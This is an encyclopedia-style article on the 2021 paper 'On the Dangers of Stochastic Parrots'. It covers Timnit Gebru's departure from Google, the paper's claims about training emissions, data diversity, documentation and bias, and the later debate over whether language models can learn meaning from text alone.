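# "Stochastic parrots": the 2021 paper on large language models and the debate over machine understanding

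## The paper and the dispute over it at Google

"Stochastic parrot" is a name for a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Stochastic means governed by chance. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, coined the phrase for a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Most of the paper concerns the costs and risks of building ever larger systems of this kind. It became famous before most people could read it, because Google had told the employees who co-wrote it to withdraw it or take their names off it, and Timnit Gebru, one of those employees, lost her job in the dispute that followed. People have since used the phrase in different ways. Some use it to say that language models copy their training text, others that the models have no picture of the world, no access to meaning, or no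 intention behind what they write. Evidence against one of these claims does not necessarily refute the others.

### How a language model writes

The paper defines a language model as a system trained to predict a token (a word or part of a word) from the text around it.

Given the text *The parrot ate the*, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, say 0.5 to *seed*, 0.3 to *fruit*, 0.15 to *cracker*, and 0.05 to all the others combined. The program running the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. If it draws *fruit*, the text becomes *The parrot ate the fruit*, and the model computes new probabilities, perhaps 0.6 for a full stop, 0.3 for *and*, and 0.1 for the rest. If the program then draws *and*, the continuation is *fruit and*, which had a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A second run from the same four words could easily produce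 different text. An essay is generated the same way, one token at a time, with each set of probabilities depending on the text so far.

The probabilities come from the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. During training, an algorithm works through an enormous body of text and keeps shifting the parameters a little, so that the token that really stood in each place becomes more probable. (Some models, including Google's BERT, learn to fill gaps in a text instead of continuing it. The paper counts them as language models too.)

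Gebru and her co-authors were writing in autumn 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. BERT, from 2019, had 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI had released that summer, had 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many, and 570 gigabytes of training text. It could write fluent sonnets, jokes and computer code, but it only continued the text it was given. A user who typed in a question might get an answer or more questions of the same sort, since both follow questions on the web.

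Developers have since added post-training, a stage after prediction training that shapes how a model answers. In one form, people rate competing answers, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. In another, the model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code that has to pass tests, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. A post-trained model still writes token by token from a set of probabilities, but those probabilities no longer only estimate what some writer would have put next. The paper's definition, which covers only the prediction task, therefore describes the systems of 2020 more fully than today's.

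### The authors

*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), a feature in *Wired*, is the fullest account of how the paper came about. Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied the social effects of AI. In September 2020 she learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of large language models without inviting her team. The same month she wrote to Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, to ask whether Bender had published anything on the ethics of these models. Bender hadn't, and the two decided to write a paper together. Bender brought in a graduate student, Angelina McMillan-Major, and Gebru brought in her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, and three more members of their team.

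That makes seven people, but the published paper lists only four names. One is "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a pseudonym for Mitchell, whose affiliation is given as "The Aether". Google would not let its employees sign the paper, and Mitchell still worked there when the final copy was due on 22 January 2021. Gebru, who no longer worked there, signed under her own name. "The Aether" seems to allude to "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google", Gebru's written answer to the paper's anonymous critics inside the company.

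According to a note at the end of the paper, it had seven authors, some of whom had to remove their names because their employer required it. Bender (2022), in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, the slides of a talk, named the missing three as Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. The published paper lists all three among the people thanked for comments. One early news report, MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), counted only six collaborators, but Google's description of the team at the time is also consistent with seven.

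### From submission to 2 December

The authors submitted the paper by 7 October to FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. It was a survey that argued a position and contained no new experiments. According to Bender, Google approved it internally before submission, and the authors sent it to more than 30 people for comment while the conference was reviewing it. Mitchell expected readers to find it boring. When Gebru mentioned the draft that October to Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, he replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it".

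About a week before Thanksgiving, Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Dean's division, called Gebru into a video meeting at short notice. Kacholia told her to retract the paper or remove her name and those of her Google colleagues from it by 27 November. Gebru was not allowed a copy of the document containing the objections, so her manager, Samy Bengio, read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's recollection and notes, as Simonite reports them, the objections were that the paper treated its topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and the document contained no requests for specific edits.

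Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page reply. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that Kacholia's only response, the following Monday, was to ask her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or taken the names off.

On Tuesday 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she told Kacholia she would take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and if it set up a more transparent process for future work. Otherwise she would leave, once she'd had time to see her team through the change. In the second, sent to an internal list for women in Google's AI lab, she accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because the documents changed nothing.

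Kacholia replied on 2 December that Google would not meet the conditions and accepted Gebru's resignation. Gebru's employment would end sooner than she had proposed, Kacholia wrote, because parts of the email to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru was on a road trip and learned of the decision when one of her staff wrote to ask whether she had resigned.

### Resigned or fired?

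Google has maintained that Gebru resigned. Dean told staff in a message that she had set conditions and had said she would leave if Google didn't meet them, and he wrote that "we accept and respect her decision to resign". Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed his message in full beside Gebru's. Gebru wrote on Twitter that night, in posts that the Columbia Journalism Review quoted, that Dean had fired her over her email to the women's list. According to VentureBeat, she objected that Google had told her staff it was accepting a resignation she had never offered.

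Both sides agree that Gebru named conditions for staying and that she meant to leave later, on a date she and Google would settle together. Google rejected the conditions and ended her employment immediately. It also cited her conduct as a reason, which an employer simply accepting a resignation would not need to do. "Fired" therefore describes what happened on 2 December better than "resigned", although she had threatened to resign. Dean's message left out that she had offered to take her name off the paper.

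### Dean's objections

Dean criticized both the handling of the paper and its scholarship. He wrote that the authors had shared it only a day before the conference deadline, when Google required two weeks, and that someone had approved it for submission without waiting for reviewers. He also wrote that the paper "ignored too much relevant research". In his account, it discussed the environmental impact of large models but left out later work that made them much more efficient, and it raised concerns about bias without taking account of recent research on reducing it.

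The procedural complaint is hard to reconcile with normal practice at the company. Dean conceded in his message that the paper had approval. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she began it, and that in two months they had responded only with requests for updates.

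Dean's criticism of the paper's scholarship may have been partly right. MIT Technology Review, which had obtained the draft from Bender, found that its 128 references included work on shrinking models and reducing the computing power they need. They also included work on measuring bias, but Dean had asked for work on reducing it. Authors can fill such a gap quickly, and Bender said she was open to adding references, so missing citations don't explain an order to retract. The conference accepted the paper on 22 December, and its main reviewers, who did not know the authors' identities, had finished before the story reached the press.

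Neither of Dean's scholarly objections touched the claim that language models lack understanding. He had no public quarrel with the parrot.

Who at Google decided against the paper, and why, remains unclear. Gebru and others believed that the company was suppressing criticism of a technology it hoped to make money from; its search engine already used BERT. Simonite also heard a theory that other responsible-AI groups at Google, closer to the product teams, felt that Gebru was intruding on their area of work. Some colleagues had found her hard to work with. One Google researcher told him that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm", citing a heated argument on a mailing list that summer. Google explained the secrecy by saying that managers feared she would spread their feedback around the company.

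### The protest and Mitchell's dismissal

By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a petition that called the affair "unprecedented research censorship". Gebru's former team wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking for an apology, Gebru's reinstatement and Kacholia's reassignment. Nine Democrats in Congress also wrote to him. David Baker, a director with 16 years at the company, resigned in protest. Bengio later left for Apple.

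Mitchell had begun documenting how the company had treated Gebru. People inside Google told Simonite that she wrote a script to extract her own notes on alleged discrimination from her work email account. In January 2021 Google locked her out of its network. The company told Fortune (2021) that its systems had detected an account that had "exfiltrated thousands of files and shared them with multiple external accounts". It dismissed her on 19 February. In a statement to Axios (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021), it cited "multiple violations of our code of conduct" and of its security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell's lawyers said that Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. The two accounts don't strictly conflict, since Google described what she did with the files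 and her lawyers described what they believed was its motive for firing her.

The paper came out at FAccT's online meeting, held from 3 to 10 March 2021. The organisers had dropped Google as a sponsor.

Dean announced that Google had finished an internal inquiry into Gebru's exit, and said he was sorry that the company had not handled it "with more sensitivity". He promised researchers firmer guidance on Google's goals and priorities. A Google source told Simonite this meant that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. The change added reviewers, whereas Gebru had wanted to know who was reviewing her work. One researcher, Nicholas Carlini, had already complained internally that company lawyers had played down the problems reported in a different paper on language models and removed mentions of Google's own technology.

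### How the phrase spread

For a year and a half, the phrase was used mainly by people who followed AI ethics and reporters covering Google. ChatGPT brought it to a wider public. In December 2022, days after the chatbot's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on Twitter, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Tyson, in *LLM?*, traces the joke to the 2021 paper. The joke suggests that people, too, may only be predicting the next word. It treats the phrase as a claim about minds and leaves out the paper's concerns about energy use and training data.

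Bender's list of press coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*, shows how widely the phrase spread after that. By November 2023 The New Yorker had run a cartoonist's sketchbook titled "Is My Toddler a Stochastic Parrot?" The American Dialect Society, a group of language scholars, chose the phrase as the AI-related word of 2023 in its annual vote. Gebru's new research institute, DAIR, reports the choice on *Stochastic Parrots Day* (2023), a page about an event held to mark the paper's second anniversary.

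Later the Computer History Museum in California held a debate between Bender and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI on whether chatbots really understand. Bubeck was the lead author of the 2023 paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". The museum called the event "The Great Chatbot Debate" and titled its article about it *Parrots vs. Sparks*.

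## What the paper said about cost, data and bias

Bender and colleagues argued that language models had grown so large that their environmental impact should be considered first. Their main evidence was an estimate that training a single model had emitted 284 tonnes of CO2, while the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. The training estimate turned out to be 88 times too high, although this weakened their argument less than one might expect.

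### The 284 tonnes

The number came from a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues. It was for a neural architecture search, in which a program tries many designs for a model and keeps the ones that do best. Google researchers had used the search to find a design called the Evolved Transformer. They hadn't published how much energy the search took, so Strubell's team worked it out from the description of the method.

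In April 2021, a month after the parrots paper came out, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) recalculated the estimate from Google's internal data and got 3.2 tonnes. One of its co-authors was Jeff Dean, who had objected to the parrots paper's treatment of energy. A follow-up, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), split the error into two parts. Strubell's team had assumed that the search tested every candidate design on the full-size task, when it used a small stand-in task, so their estimate of the computation was 18.7 times too high. The remaining factor of about 5 came from assuming older graphics chips and an average data centre instead of Google's own. Patterson and his co-authors called the mistake understandable, since outsiders couldn't see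 the relevant records, and listed the parrots paper among those that had repeated it.

The comparison with a person's yearly emissions had another weakness, because a company runs an architecture search once and then reuses the design. Training a medium-sized Evolved Transformer emitted about 2.4 kilograms, and Google saved 48.5 tonnes by using the design for a single chatbot, 15 times what the search had emitted. Bender and her co-authors did mention the search but described the 284 tonnes as the emissions of a "training procedure", which suggests that training every new model emits that much. They also cited an estimate that architecture search cost $150,000 in computing for each gain of 0.1 on BLEU, a standard score for translation quality. That estimate was too high for the same reason.

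Oddly enough, Patterson and colleagues also supplied a better example for the argument they were correcting. They calculated the emissions of GPT-3, a real large language model, in two steps:

energy = number of chips × power per chip × hours × data-centre overhead

emissions = energy × CO2 per unit of electricity

OpenAI had trained GPT-3 for 14.8 days on 10,000 chips drawing 330 watts each, in a data centre where cooling and other overheads added 10% to the energy used. That comes to 1,287 megawatt-hours. At the American average of 0.429 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, the emissions were 552 tonnes, nearly twice the discredited figure and about what 110 people emit in a year. The 552 tonnes do not include emissions from failed and preliminary runs or from making the chips.

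"Stochastic Parrots" used a bad example for a claim that was roughly right about the largest models of the day. The 552 tonnes is about what a full passenger jet emits on three round trips between San Francisco and New York, and the electricity was around 0.012% of what Microsoft, which ran the data centre, used that year.

### Training and use

In their 2022 follow-up, Patterson and colleagues predicted that the total carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink before 2030 if developers adopted efficient designs, specialised chips and clean, well-run data centres. They pointed to GLaM, a Google model that outperformed GPT-3 about 18 months later with about one-fourteenth of the emissions. GLaM took 2.8 times less energy to train, but most of the reduction came from its location, since the electricity in Oklahoma, where Google trained it, was about five times cleaner.

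Efficiency has kept improving since then, but demand has grown faster. The International Energy Agency reported in its 2026 summary, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and consumption at those built for AI rose by 50%. The agency expected the total to reach 950 TWh by 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. In November its projection was roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

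Individual training runs also use far more electricity than they used to. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, Ritchie cites a reported 0.31 TWh for training xAI's Grok 4, about 240 times the figure for GPT-3. Companies don't publish how much electricity they use for training in total, so outsiders can't be certain that the 2022 forecast has failed, but it seems to have.

A single chatbot query uses little electricity. Google has reported 0.24 watt-hours for the median text query to Gemini, and Sam Altman has given about 0.34 for the average ChatGPT query. At 0.3 watt-hours each, a hundred queries use 30 watt-hours, roughly what the average American uses in a minute. AI agents, which plan and carry out a task in several steps, use much more, at several to tens of watt-hours per task for the chips alone. Ritchie estimates that someone who gives an agent 24 heavy tasks a day might use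 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, enough for one cycle of a tumble dryer.

Bender and her co-authors wrote that the energy needed to use language models might "greatly outweigh" the energy needed to train them in the long run, at least for models in commercial products. Use probably already took more energy than training when they wrote this. Patterson's team found that running trained models took the larger part of Google's machine-learning energy in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and cited an estimate by the chipmaker Nvidia that use made up 80–90% of the machine-learning workload. More recently, the IEA judged that the balance has "already shifted decisively from training to inference" (the technical word for use), as quoted in the newsletter article *The IEA Weighs in*.

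Chat accounts for surprisingly little of this. Ritchie cites an IEA calculation that ten billion text queries a day, at a generous 1 watt-hour each, would use 3.65 TWh a year, about 2% of the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres consumed in 2025. Training doesn't obviously account for the rest, because it would take 500 runs the size of Grok 4's to use 155 TWh. Ritchie's best guess is that most of the electricity goes to AI built into other services, such as search summaries, social media feeds, advertising and office software. Companies don't release the breakdown, although the 2021 paper called for energy use to be reported.

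### Who bears the cost

Bender and her co-authors were less concerned with the total environmental harm than with who bore it. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which the sea may cover by 2100, or the 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan in 2020, to bear the environmental harm of English language models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

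This argument depends on AI making a noticeable difference to the climate, not on the 284 tonnes, and so far AI's share is small. Ritchie estimates that AI used about 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025. The IEA expects the emissions of all data centres to double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, which would still be around 2% of what the electricity sector emits. The strain on power grids falls mostly on rich places. Data centres use more than 20% of the electricity in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia. Flooded countries do suffer from AI's emissions while getting little of the benefit, as "Stochastic Parrots" said, but the same is true of nearly everything else that runs on fossil fuel.

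### Why a bigger dataset is not a more diverse one

Bender and colleagues argued that even a crawl of the whole web would not contain everybody's point of view, because people drop out at every step between having an opinion and having it appear in a training set.

Some people never get online, and the internet overrepresents young people and people in rich countries. The skew is stronger on some sites. OpenAI built GPT-2's training set from pages that Reddit users had linked to. According to a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Between 8.8% and 15% of Wikipedia's contributors were women or girls.

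Others join but then leave or are forced out. The authors cite research documenting cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but left up the accounts that sent the threats. People who move elsewhere may write on sites that crawlers are less likely to reach. Older people in the US and Britain, for example, discuss age discrimination on blogs that few other sites link to.

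Developers then filter the data. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a program to pick out the pages of a huge web crawl that most resembled Wikipedia, a collection of books, and pages Reddit users had linked to. This removed a lot of gibberish, but nobody measured what else it removed. Google's Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus left out every page containing any of about 400 "bad words", mostly about sex. The list included *twink*, a slang word for a young gay man, so it would have removed ordinary conversation among gay people along with pornography. Later in 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues, including Margaret Mitchell, examined the corpus and found that the list had removed pages mentioning gay people, and text in African American English, at higher rates than other text.

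The steps give good reason to think that web text underrepresents some people. The Reddit figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Reddit's users chose the links but other people wrote the pages. The authors also concluded, without directly comparing the two, that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in the training data than in the population. That may be true, but knowing who writes on the web isn't enough to establish it.

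"Stochastic Parrots" also described a problem it called value-lock. A model trained on a fixed collection of text reflects the attitudes of the time when the text was collected, even as social movements change how people speak. As Black Lives Matter grew, Wikipedia editors wrote more articles on police shootings and created or updated articles on earlier ones. A model trained before then would have learned from the older, less complete coverage. The authors thought that even large companies probably couldn't afford to retrain often enough to keep up.

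That prediction has not held up well. The big developers now release new models several times a year, and many chatbots can search the web. "Stochastic Parrots" also suggested that further training on carefully chosen text might help, and Bender later cited a 2021 OpenAI study as a partial demonstration. Developers now routinely make this sort of adjustment in post-training. As a result, value-lock depends partly on which values the company selects, however recent the data is.

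### Documentation debt

Nobody can correct for gaps in a dataset without knowing what is in it. The authors used the term "documentation debt" for when developers have undocumented datasets that have grown too large to document afterwards. GPT-3's 570 gigabytes of training text contain roughly 95 billion words, which would take one person about 700 years to read without sleeping. The authors recommended that developers set aside money for documentation at the start and collect only as much text as they could document with that money.

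No leading developer has accepted such a limit. In her 2022 slides, Bender answered "Yes, but…" to the question of whether documentation had become more mainstream. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models there to publish a summary of their training content. Companies with models already on the market have until August 2027. The official template includes the main datasets and a list of the most heavily scraped web domains. Readers can learn from the summary that a company used a given site, but not which of its pages were kept after filtering. Much of the trouble described in the previous section arose in that filtering.

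AI companies voluntarily disclose less than they did in 2024. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, academic researchers score companies out of 100 on how much they reveal, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition. Training data was among the subjects companies revealed least about. The paper's diagnosis of the documentation problem looks at least as sound now as it did in 2021, but almost no one has adopted the remedy it proposed.

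### Bias and misplaced trust

A language model learns prejudice the same way it learns grammar, from patterns in its training text. If *woman doctor* is common in that text and *man doctor* is rare, the model will assign a higher probability to doctors being men unless the context indicates otherwise. Filters for offensive words don't catch this kind of bias because it can be expressed without them. Bender and colleagues give the example of someone describing a woman's account of sexism as a *tantrum*.

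"Stochastic Parrots" cited a study which found that BERT associated phrases about disabled people with negative words. The study's lead author, Ben Hutchinson, was one of the Google researchers missing from the author list of "Stochastic Parrots". Another cited study showed that models like GPT-3 could produce abusive text from inoffensive prompts. The same study found that GPT-2's training data included 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from banned Reddit forums.

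The authors expected models to amplify such patterns as well as repeat them. For example, suppose 60% of the sentences about doctors in the training text use *he*. A program that draws words at random according to the model's probabilities will write *he* about 60% of the time, but one that always takes the most likely word will write it every time. People publish the output, readers absorb it, and the next web crawl collects it to train a later model.

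Harm can also come from ordinary mistakes that readers trust. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man over a Facebook post that said "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software had translated this as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. The case shows that people may act on a fluent mistranslation, but it is little evidence about the effects of model size, since the error involved one short phrase and a translation system older than any of the models in the paper. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" used it to argue that larger models would make the problem worse, because a long, smooth translation contains fewer awkward spots that might warn a reader.

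Developers have since trained their models to avoid openly prejudiced answers, which makes the remaining bias harder to measure. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found a way around this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They gave models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and asked them to judge the writer without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, and in hypothetical trials they were more likely to convict them and to sentence them to death. Some of the same models described Black people favourably when asked about them directly. Training on human ratings had reduced the models' open prejudice but not their hidden prejudice, which was no weaker in larger models than in smaller ones.

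The newest model in that study was GPT-4, from 2023, so the exact figures don't apply to the systems of 2026. But the study still supports the parrots paper's warning that an audit finds only the biases its designers thought to look for, since asking these models only about race would have missed the bias.

### Is size the problem?

Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, published a criticism of the paper in January 2021. He agreed with most of it, but objected that its title asks whether language models can be too big, while most of the dangers the paper describes have little to do with size. He also thought the paper was one-sided. He wrote that it assumes a good model should reflect the world as its authors would like it to be, without presenting this as a political view or mentioning the alternative view that a model should reflect language as people really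 use it.

Bias is not specific to large models. Much of the paper's own evidence of bias comes from BERT and even smaller systems, and a small model trained on prejudiced text will be prejudiced too. Some of the paper's other arguments do depend on size. Bigger models cost more to train, and their datasets are harder to document. The paper also cites an experiment in which larger models were more likely than small ones to reveal personal information from their training text.

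The charge of one-sidedness is harder to settle. The authors wrote that building any definition of acceptable speech into software is "necessarily political", and they discussed a benefit of large models, better automatic captions for deaf people. But they applied the word *political* to developers' choices and hardly at all to their own. There are also good reasons to want a model that reflects how people actually talk. For instance, software for detecting abuse needs examples of it. But Goldberg's alternative has its own difficulty, because a filtered web crawl isn't a faithful record of how people use language either.

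### What the authors recommended

Most of the recommendations concern what more researchers should do before they start building: weigh the energy and money a project will take, choose and document its data, and consult the people it might hurt. The authors suggested borrowing the pre-mortem from business, an exercise in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to the causes. They wanted researchers to spend less effort on topping leaderboards and more on finding out how models accomplish their tasks. They also raised the possibility of regulation and of watermarks to make machine-written text detectable. They used their strongest language about software designed to pass for human, which they called "a bright line in ethical AI development".

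Developers kept building ever larger models despite the paper's central request to step back from doing so. By April 2022 Google had trained PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. In her slides that September, Bender asked whether development had slowed down and answered "No".

Bender has since said that the paper left out the labour behind the models. It discusses at length the people whose words end up in a dataset and the people a model's output may harm, but not the workers who label text and rate answers. Post-training has made that work far more important than it was in 2020. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could build a filter to keep such material out of ChatGPT.

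## What the phrase means and the argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

Bender and her co-authors defined a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using "probabilistic information about how they combine, but without any reference to meaning". Form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Bender and her co-authors also wrote that a model's text is "not grounded in communicative intent", which is what a speaker wants to get across, or in any picture of the world or of the reader's thoughts. They expected people to trust this text too readily because it reads as if someone meant it, though in their view nobody did.

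People now use "stochastic parrot" to make four different claims about a language model:

- It copies its training text.
- It uses surface patterns of words and has no world model, that is, no internal representation of the situation a text describes.
- It has no access to meaning.
- It has no communicative intent and answers for nothing it says.

The paper makes all of these claims except that models only copy. Stitching pieces together produces new sequences, and the paper treats memorised text as a separate risk. But the word *parrot* suggests copying. An account of the American Dialect Society's vote in Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab* described models as programmed to "parrot back plausible-sounding synthetic text", which mixes copying with producing new text.

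In a footnote, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" discusses programs that steer a model towards a chosen topic or style, and argues that steering is not communicative intent. To tell the two apart, it suggests asking whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of its output. That depends on people as well as software. A law that made companies liable for their chatbots' false statements would change the answer without changing the model. Accountability is therefore an odd test for intent, although it is a good thing to ask about a chatbot.

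### "In the eye of the beholder"

GPT-3, given an opening question about a Russian mercenary group, wrote a whole question-and-answer session that stayed on topic and included a detailed career for the group's leader. Bender and her co-authors called the text only "seemingly coherent", because they thought "coherence is in fact in the eye of the beholder".

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that readers supply much of the meaning they find in a text. When people talk, each keeps track of what the other believes and wants, and of what they both know. Similarly, readers build a partial picture of an author they have never met and use it to fill in what the words leave out. They do this even when there is no author, so they see a mind behind GPT-3's text too.

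Readers imagine an author behind fluent text whether or not the system that produced it understands anything, so fluency is poor evidence of understanding. This tendency does not show that understanding is absent, and for that claim the paper relies mainly on an earlier argument.

### Bender and Koller's argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system that meets nothing but form in its training has "a priori no way to learn meaning". (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

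1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke.
2. The training text of a language model contains only form.
3. Form alone does not provide enough information to work out the relation.
4. So a model trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

In their notation, meaning is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* an intent, and understanding is the process of getting from *e* to *i*. The conventional meaning of an expression, which stays the same whoever uses it, takes a listener only part of the way. Bender (2026) gives an example in the lecture slides *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*. Someone wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining, and the other person answers yes. The first concludes that the other thinks they should take the umbrella, and the other replies, "I didn't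 say that". The conventional meaning of *yes* settles whether it is raining, but the first person was guessing that the speaker also intended to give advice about the umbrella.

The argument has two well-known forerunners. In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room (1980), a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules in books. From outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but Searle held that there is no understanding anywhere inside it. In 1990, Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols can connect to anything besides other symbols. Someone who knows no Chinese can't learn the language from a Chinese dictionary, because every definition consists of more Chinese words.

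Searle assumed that the room's answers were perfect, but Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would eventually make mistakes that showed it did not understand meaning.

### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. It is excellent at spotting statistical patterns but knows no English and can't see the islands. After listening long enough, it can predict B's replies very accurately. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

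O manages small talk well enough. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks for B's experiences and suggestions. O can't build the catapult because it doesn't know what *coconut* or *rope* refers to. But it may have noticed that these words appear in the same kinds of messages as *mango* and *nail*, and that B often answered such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that reply. A may well be satisfied, but only because she supplies the reply's meaning herself.

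Finally, a bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. O has nothing useful to say, and A would discover the deception if she survived. When Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

Today's chatbots can give sensible advice about bears. An obvious explanation is that the web contains a lot of writing about bears and weapons, whereas O heard only two people chatting. Bender and Koller argued that the amount of text makes no difference, because people constantly form new intents, and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But memorising isn't the only alternative to understanding. A pocket calculator can correctly do sums that nobody has ever typed into it, because it follows a procedure that works for all of them. A model might learn general procedures for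 answering messages too.

The story also conflates the ability to recognise objects with the ability to give instructions. Recognising a coconut requires some contact with coconuts or pictures of them, but telling A how to tie sticks together only requires writing a message, and other people's messages may contain enough information to write a good one.

### Does meaning have to reach outside language?

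In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at Berkeley, and Felix Hill of DeepMind disagreed with Bender and Koller about where meaning comes from. They argued that a word's meaning comes mostly from how its concept relates to other concepts, an idea philosophers call conceptual role theory. People understand *perpetual motion machine* although no such machine can exist. They also know what a postage stamp is, though a stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see, or exist only online. It is a stamp because of its connection with paying, letters and delivery. When credit cards changed how people pay, people knew at once that they could use them to buy stamps.

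On this view, a model that has learned how *stamp*, *letter* and *deliver* go together already has part of the meaning of *stamp*. A model can learn these relations from text because people's concepts shaped the text, just as an astronomer can learn about gravity from the moon's movements. The octopus lacks some of the meaning of *coconut*, such as what one looks like, but it has the rest. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference, the link between a word and the thing it stands for, as one optional part of a concept's role.

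Piantadosi and Hill's examples, such as perpetual motion machines, work better against the octopus story than against Bender and Koller's definition, which doesn't require every word to stand for a physical object. It allows intents about bank accounts, or about a purely imaginary world in the speaker's mind. Bender and Koller had also argued that relations among expressions, however elaborate, leave out the purpose of language, which is to convey intents to other people. Piantadosi and Hill answered that models may have intents in a modest sense, since their words come from structured internal states and probably involve some implicit planning. Experiments can test whether models plan, but they can't settle whether that kind of planning is enough to count as meaning something.

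Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accepted that meaning requires reference but denied that reference requires contact with the thing referred to. Suppose ants crawling through sand happen to trace the words *Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete*. The ants have said nothing. Now suppose a student called Luke texts the same words, having read only one mistaken sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke has said something false about Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved the result. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better, but the name still refers to Peano because Luke got it from a community of speakers whose use of it goes back to Peano.

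The names in a model's training text have the same history. If a model counts as a member of the speech community, the word *Peano* in its output refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether it does. Membership may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others use them, and a sceptic can say that such an intention requires consciousness or some sense of self.

Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the octopus's word *coconut* could refer to coconuts without the octopus knowing what a coconut is. As they point out, they are asking whether a model's words refer to things, whereas Bender and Koller asked whether a model can learn what its words refer to. If a chatbot's words do refer, its sentences would be meaningful English, but that wouldn't show that the chatbot understands them.

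### Do models still learn only from text?

Bender and Koller restricted their conclusion to systems trained only to predict text, and they invented two deliberately unfair tests to show why. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never sees what a program does when it runs. It then has to give a program's output. In the other, a model trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

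Developers now supply much of what these tests leave out by training models on pictures paired with descriptions and by letting models run code and read the results. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, single out post-training on checkable tasks as especially powerful in mathematics and coding. A model trained this way by running Java programs has received the information that was missing from the thought experiment.

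Bender and Koller granted most of this in advance. They wrote that a system with extra data of the right kind could conceivably learn meaning, to the extent that the data represents communicative intent. Strictly speaking, their argument doesn't apply to most of today's chatbots. To use it against these chatbots, a critic would have to show that the extra training still leaves out something essential.

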